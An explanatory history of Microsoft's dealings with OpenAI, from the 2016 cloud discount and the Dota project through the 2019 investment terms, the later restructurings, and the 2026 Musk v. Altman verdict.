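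Microsoft's publicity staff did not want to promote the Dota project anyway. Zander told Nadella in August 2017 that they had taken his earlier guidance to mean that Microsoft did not want "machines beating humans", and that they opposed any push on it. Zander thought they were being too literal. Dota was OpenAI's most famous work at the time, so a duty to promote Azure would have done little for Microsoft if its own marketing department was embarrassed by the project.

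The weaker duty to give feedback may have mattered more than the missing promotion. The revised terms seem to have left feedback to OpenAI's discretion, and by January 2018 Nadella was complaining that Microsoft learned nothing from the arrangement. He may have been thinking of research results more than comments on software, in which case the original clause would not have satisfied him either. But he and Zander were both asking what Microsoft could learn or own, and neither proposed that OpenAI praise Azure more. Altman evidently also thought this mattered more to Microsoft than praise when he offered to share technology with Xbox.

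OpenAI's independence may also have helped it in these discussions. Scott feared OpenAI's criticism because AI researchers were starting to trust OpenAI, and they would have had less reason to trust it if it had been recommending Microsoft products under contract. This gave OpenAI some bargaining power, though not enough to get the compute.

Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. According to VentureBeat, the five-player system, OpenAI Five, ran on Google's cloud with 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. OpenAI had built its training software to work on both Azure and Google's cloud, so it could move a project between them without starting again (OpenAI, 2018).

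The processor cores that OpenAI rented from Google for its Dota project were preemptible, so Google could take them back at short notice. They were close to the spare computing time that Musk had wanted in 2016, and they suited the project because losing a few of them slowed training only a little. Thousands of separate machines played the game and sent their experience to a smaller group of GPUs, which did the learning together and could not be lost without interrupting it. At least for Dota, Musk's proposal would therefore have met more of OpenAI's needs than the research team's demand for certainty suggests.

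The original promotional clause would have run until September 2019. If OpenAI had signed it, it would have spent the summer of 2018 promoting Azure as its preferred cloud while training its best-known system on Google's cloud.

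## Whether the offer foreshadowed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft

In July 2019, a year after OpenAI trained its Dota system on Google's cloud, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud supplier. Microsoft had wanted publicity in 2016, but this time it obtained a licence to OpenAI's technology and a veto over changes to the organisation.

### The terms of July 2019

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that Microsoft could invest in. It was a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit arm under the nonprofit that limited what investors could earn. The terms of Microsoft's investment, which GeekWire reported from the court filings, went well beyond the arrangement that Teller had reported to Musk in 2016.

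| | Terms Teller reported, September 2016 | Investment of July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contribution | A discount of about $50 million on computing | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion |
| Choice of cloud | OpenAI could use others | Azure only |
| OpenAI's technology | No rights for Microsoft | A commercial licence |
| OpenAI's major decisions | No say for Microsoft | An effective veto for Microsoft |
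| Publicity | No duty to promote Microsoft | A joint press release |

Microsoft's veto came from the voting rules. "Major Decisions" included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, investors who don't run the business, with votes weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the others could not reach a majority without it. Microsoft could block a reorganisation, but it had no seat on OpenAI's board, and the approval rights gave it no power to choose OpenAI's research.

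In 2016 Microsoft expected to benefit from other developers, who might try Azure because OpenAI used it. By July 2019 it hoped to profit from OpenAI itself as a customer. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told Nadella that month that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure revenue. She was not much concerned about the limit on investors' profits, which she noted was larger than the value of 90% of public companies.

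The 2016 clause would have made OpenAI somewhat less credible to other researchers, but OpenAI could have stopped recommending Azure when the contract ended. The 2019 terms were much harder to escape, because OpenAI could not move its work to another cloud and needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its way out of the arrangement. OpenAI thus gave up the right to leave at any time, which had been Musk's main safeguard in 2016.

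### Later investments and the position in late 2026

Altman had persuaded Microsoft to weaken a term sheet in 2016, but in February 2021, while negotiating another investment, he offered to change one in Microsoft's favour. He told Microsoft's team that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The two companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion that March and did not disclose it until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion.

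By then, Microsoft's money was affecting OpenAI's priorities. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's applied AI work and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. The emails about the 2016 deal contain nothing comparable, since even the original term sheet left OpenAI free to choose its own research.

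Microsoft's influence also went beyond its formal rights. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, which then prepared a subsidiary to hire him and his colleagues at an estimated cost of $25 billion. While Altman negotiated his return, he asked Nadella about possible new directors. According to GeekWire's account of Nadella's testimony, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Nadella said that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

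The veto mattered most in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. An investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of the year, and OpenAI could not finish it without Microsoft's approval. OpenAI and Microsoft closed their deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received a 27% stake in the new company, valued at about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

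In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work, and according to Fortune (2025) the agreement also lifted a 2019 restriction on OpenAI raising capital. Six days after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, the supplier it had left in 2016. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that having several suppliers gave the company "compute certainty", which the research team had also wanted in 2016.

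In April 2026 the two companies loosened the arrangement again. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, which clears the way for a $50 billion investment by Amazon. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, capped at $38 billion according to The Information, a technology news site. Microsoft kept its 27% stake at the time, but the stake had fallen to about 23% by late 2026, probably because new investors had bought in.

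OpenAI still relies heavily on Microsoft. In 2026 it warned investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. But Microsoft now relies on OpenAI too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. At that rate, Microsoft takes a little over two hours to earn from OpenAI the $10 million that OpenAI promised in 2016 for three years of computing.

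OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an estimate Corden (2026) reported in August in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft has been trying to reduce its exposure by building its own advanced models, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

### Musk's reading

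Musk believes Microsoft's support drew a charity into serving a company. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he tweeted that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". He testified at the trial about the time, money and reputation he had put into founding OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the outcome to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

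The 2016 deal fits this account as a first step. The discount let OpenAI run experiments it could not have afforded at list price, and within a year it was asking for five times as much. Only a few companies could supply that much computing, and all of them would want something in return. Publicity was not enough for Microsoft, so Altman offered technology and intellectual property to Xbox in 2017. Two years later OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft itself. On this view, the promotional clause was an early version of a trade in which OpenAI later offered more in return for computing.

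Some of the best support for Musk comes from Microsoft. In March 2018, Kevin Scott learned that OpenAI planned a commercial arm and asked colleagues whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Nadella conceded under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the OpenAI nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced.

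But Microsoft did not create OpenAI's demand for computing. By 2017 Sutskever and Musk were both pressing for far more of it, and Musk himself took a request to Nadella. OpenAI says Musk accepted that year that it needed a for-profit structure, and that talks failed because he wanted full control. This account weakens his claim to have been defending the charity, but it has no bearing on how much power Microsoft later acquired.

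### Microsoft's reading

According to Nadella, Microsoft took an enormous risk on a small laboratory that nobody else would fund. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports his testimony that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk" and that the return could just as easily have been zero. He called the decision a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so its own AI teams had to go without machines that it gave to OpenAI.

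Nadella also worried about depending on OpenAI. In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. That risk gave Microsoft good reason to ask for a licence and some protection against a reorganisation. On this reading, the $15 million loss Microsoft projected in 2016 was a small early example of the same willingness to back OpenAI, and Musk approved of it.

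The claim that nobody else would help OpenAI does not hold for 2016, when Amazon was already subsidising it. The claim is more plausible for 2019, when the sum was far larger, but the evidence is mainly Nadella's own testimony. Microsoft also expected a large return by the time of its largest investment, when a January 2023 memo to its board projected $92 billion on $13 billion.

Musk's approval in 2016 cannot be taken as approval of the later deals. He accepted cheap computing after Microsoft had dropped the requirement to promote its products, and he could hardly have consented then to a veto that OpenAI granted after he had left its board. Questioned by Microsoft's lawyer, Nadella said Musk had not contacted him to object to the 2019 investment, the 2020 licence or the 2023 investment. But Musk had objected in public, and Microsoft had noticed. Notes from an October 2020 meeting record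 executives discussing the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should consider Musk's perspective.

### The case against a straight line

Microsoft turned OpenAI down in 2017 and again in early 2018. This is the main problem with both accounts, which treat 2016 as the start of a continuous story.

Microsoft's reasons for changing course had little to do with the earlier arrangement. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the investment. Nadella later testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models, built on a neural network design called the transformer, was more promising than the alternatives. Gates disagreed and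 wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI.

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so Microsoft cannot have been bidding for this work in 2016. Scott and Nadella also did not include among their reasons the "halo effect" or the new audience of developers that Microsoft had hoped for in 2016.

The clearest test of Musk's version is OpenAI's behaviour in 2018, when it took its best-known project to Google after Microsoft refused to expand the discount. If the discount had made OpenAI dependent, it should have struggled to manage after that refusal. The refusal also counts against Microsoft's version, because a company committed to supporting a laboratory that others would not fund would hardly have turned it away when it needed much more computing. OpenAI's later dependence came from the exclusivity, licence and veto of 2019, none of which Microsoft had under the terms Teller reported.

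This third account does not explain why OpenAI ended up with Microsoft rather than Google or Amazon. Part of the reason probably dates to 2016, when the deal put OpenAI's experiments on Azure and gave Altman a direct line to Nadella. Microsoft had also long feared losing OpenAI to a competitor, as shown by Nadella's 2015 message about Amazon, the January 2018 emails and his objections to directors in 2023. Evidence of what Amazon or Google would have offered in 2019 would help show how much the earlier relationship mattered. If either would have invested as much on milder terms, OpenAI's history with Microsoft probably influenced its choice.

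### The 2016 deal in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk came closest to challenging the 2016 deal directly in the amended complaint of November 2024, which added Microsoft as a defendant and alleged that the company had sold or given away cloud computing to OpenAI to injure competitors. California law forbids selling below cost for that purpose, so Microsoft's projected loss would be relevant. The purpose would be harder to prove, since Microsoft described winning a customer in its own slides, and the rival that lost the business had been offering a similar discount.

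The jury never considered this allegation. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's antitrust claims on hold indefinitely in April 2025 (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). The trial dealt instead with unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding the misuse of his donations. The judge ruled in January 2026 that he had "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing and that a jury should decide the point, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She rejected his separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, partly because he had no contract-like relationship with the company. The aiding claim centred on the $10 billion investment of 2023, as Daily Journal reports, so the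 2016 deal served mainly as background, as when Nadella described the early discounts as a loss leader on 11 May 2026.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or that he was unaware of it, until the 2023 investment. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk's September 2020 tweet about capture was also nearly four years old when he filed. Field reports in *Jury dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman* that the claim against Microsoft failed along with the claim it depended on.

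The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. She had treated the timing as a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. As of early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal had been reported.

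In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) notes that the judge has been sceptical. She had remarked after the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

The jury's verdict answered only questions about timing, so it made no finding on whether the 2016 discount was proper or what Microsoft wanted from the deal. A claim against the deal itself would have faced an even worse timing problem, because Musk approved the revised terms in September 2016 and did not sue for more than seven years.
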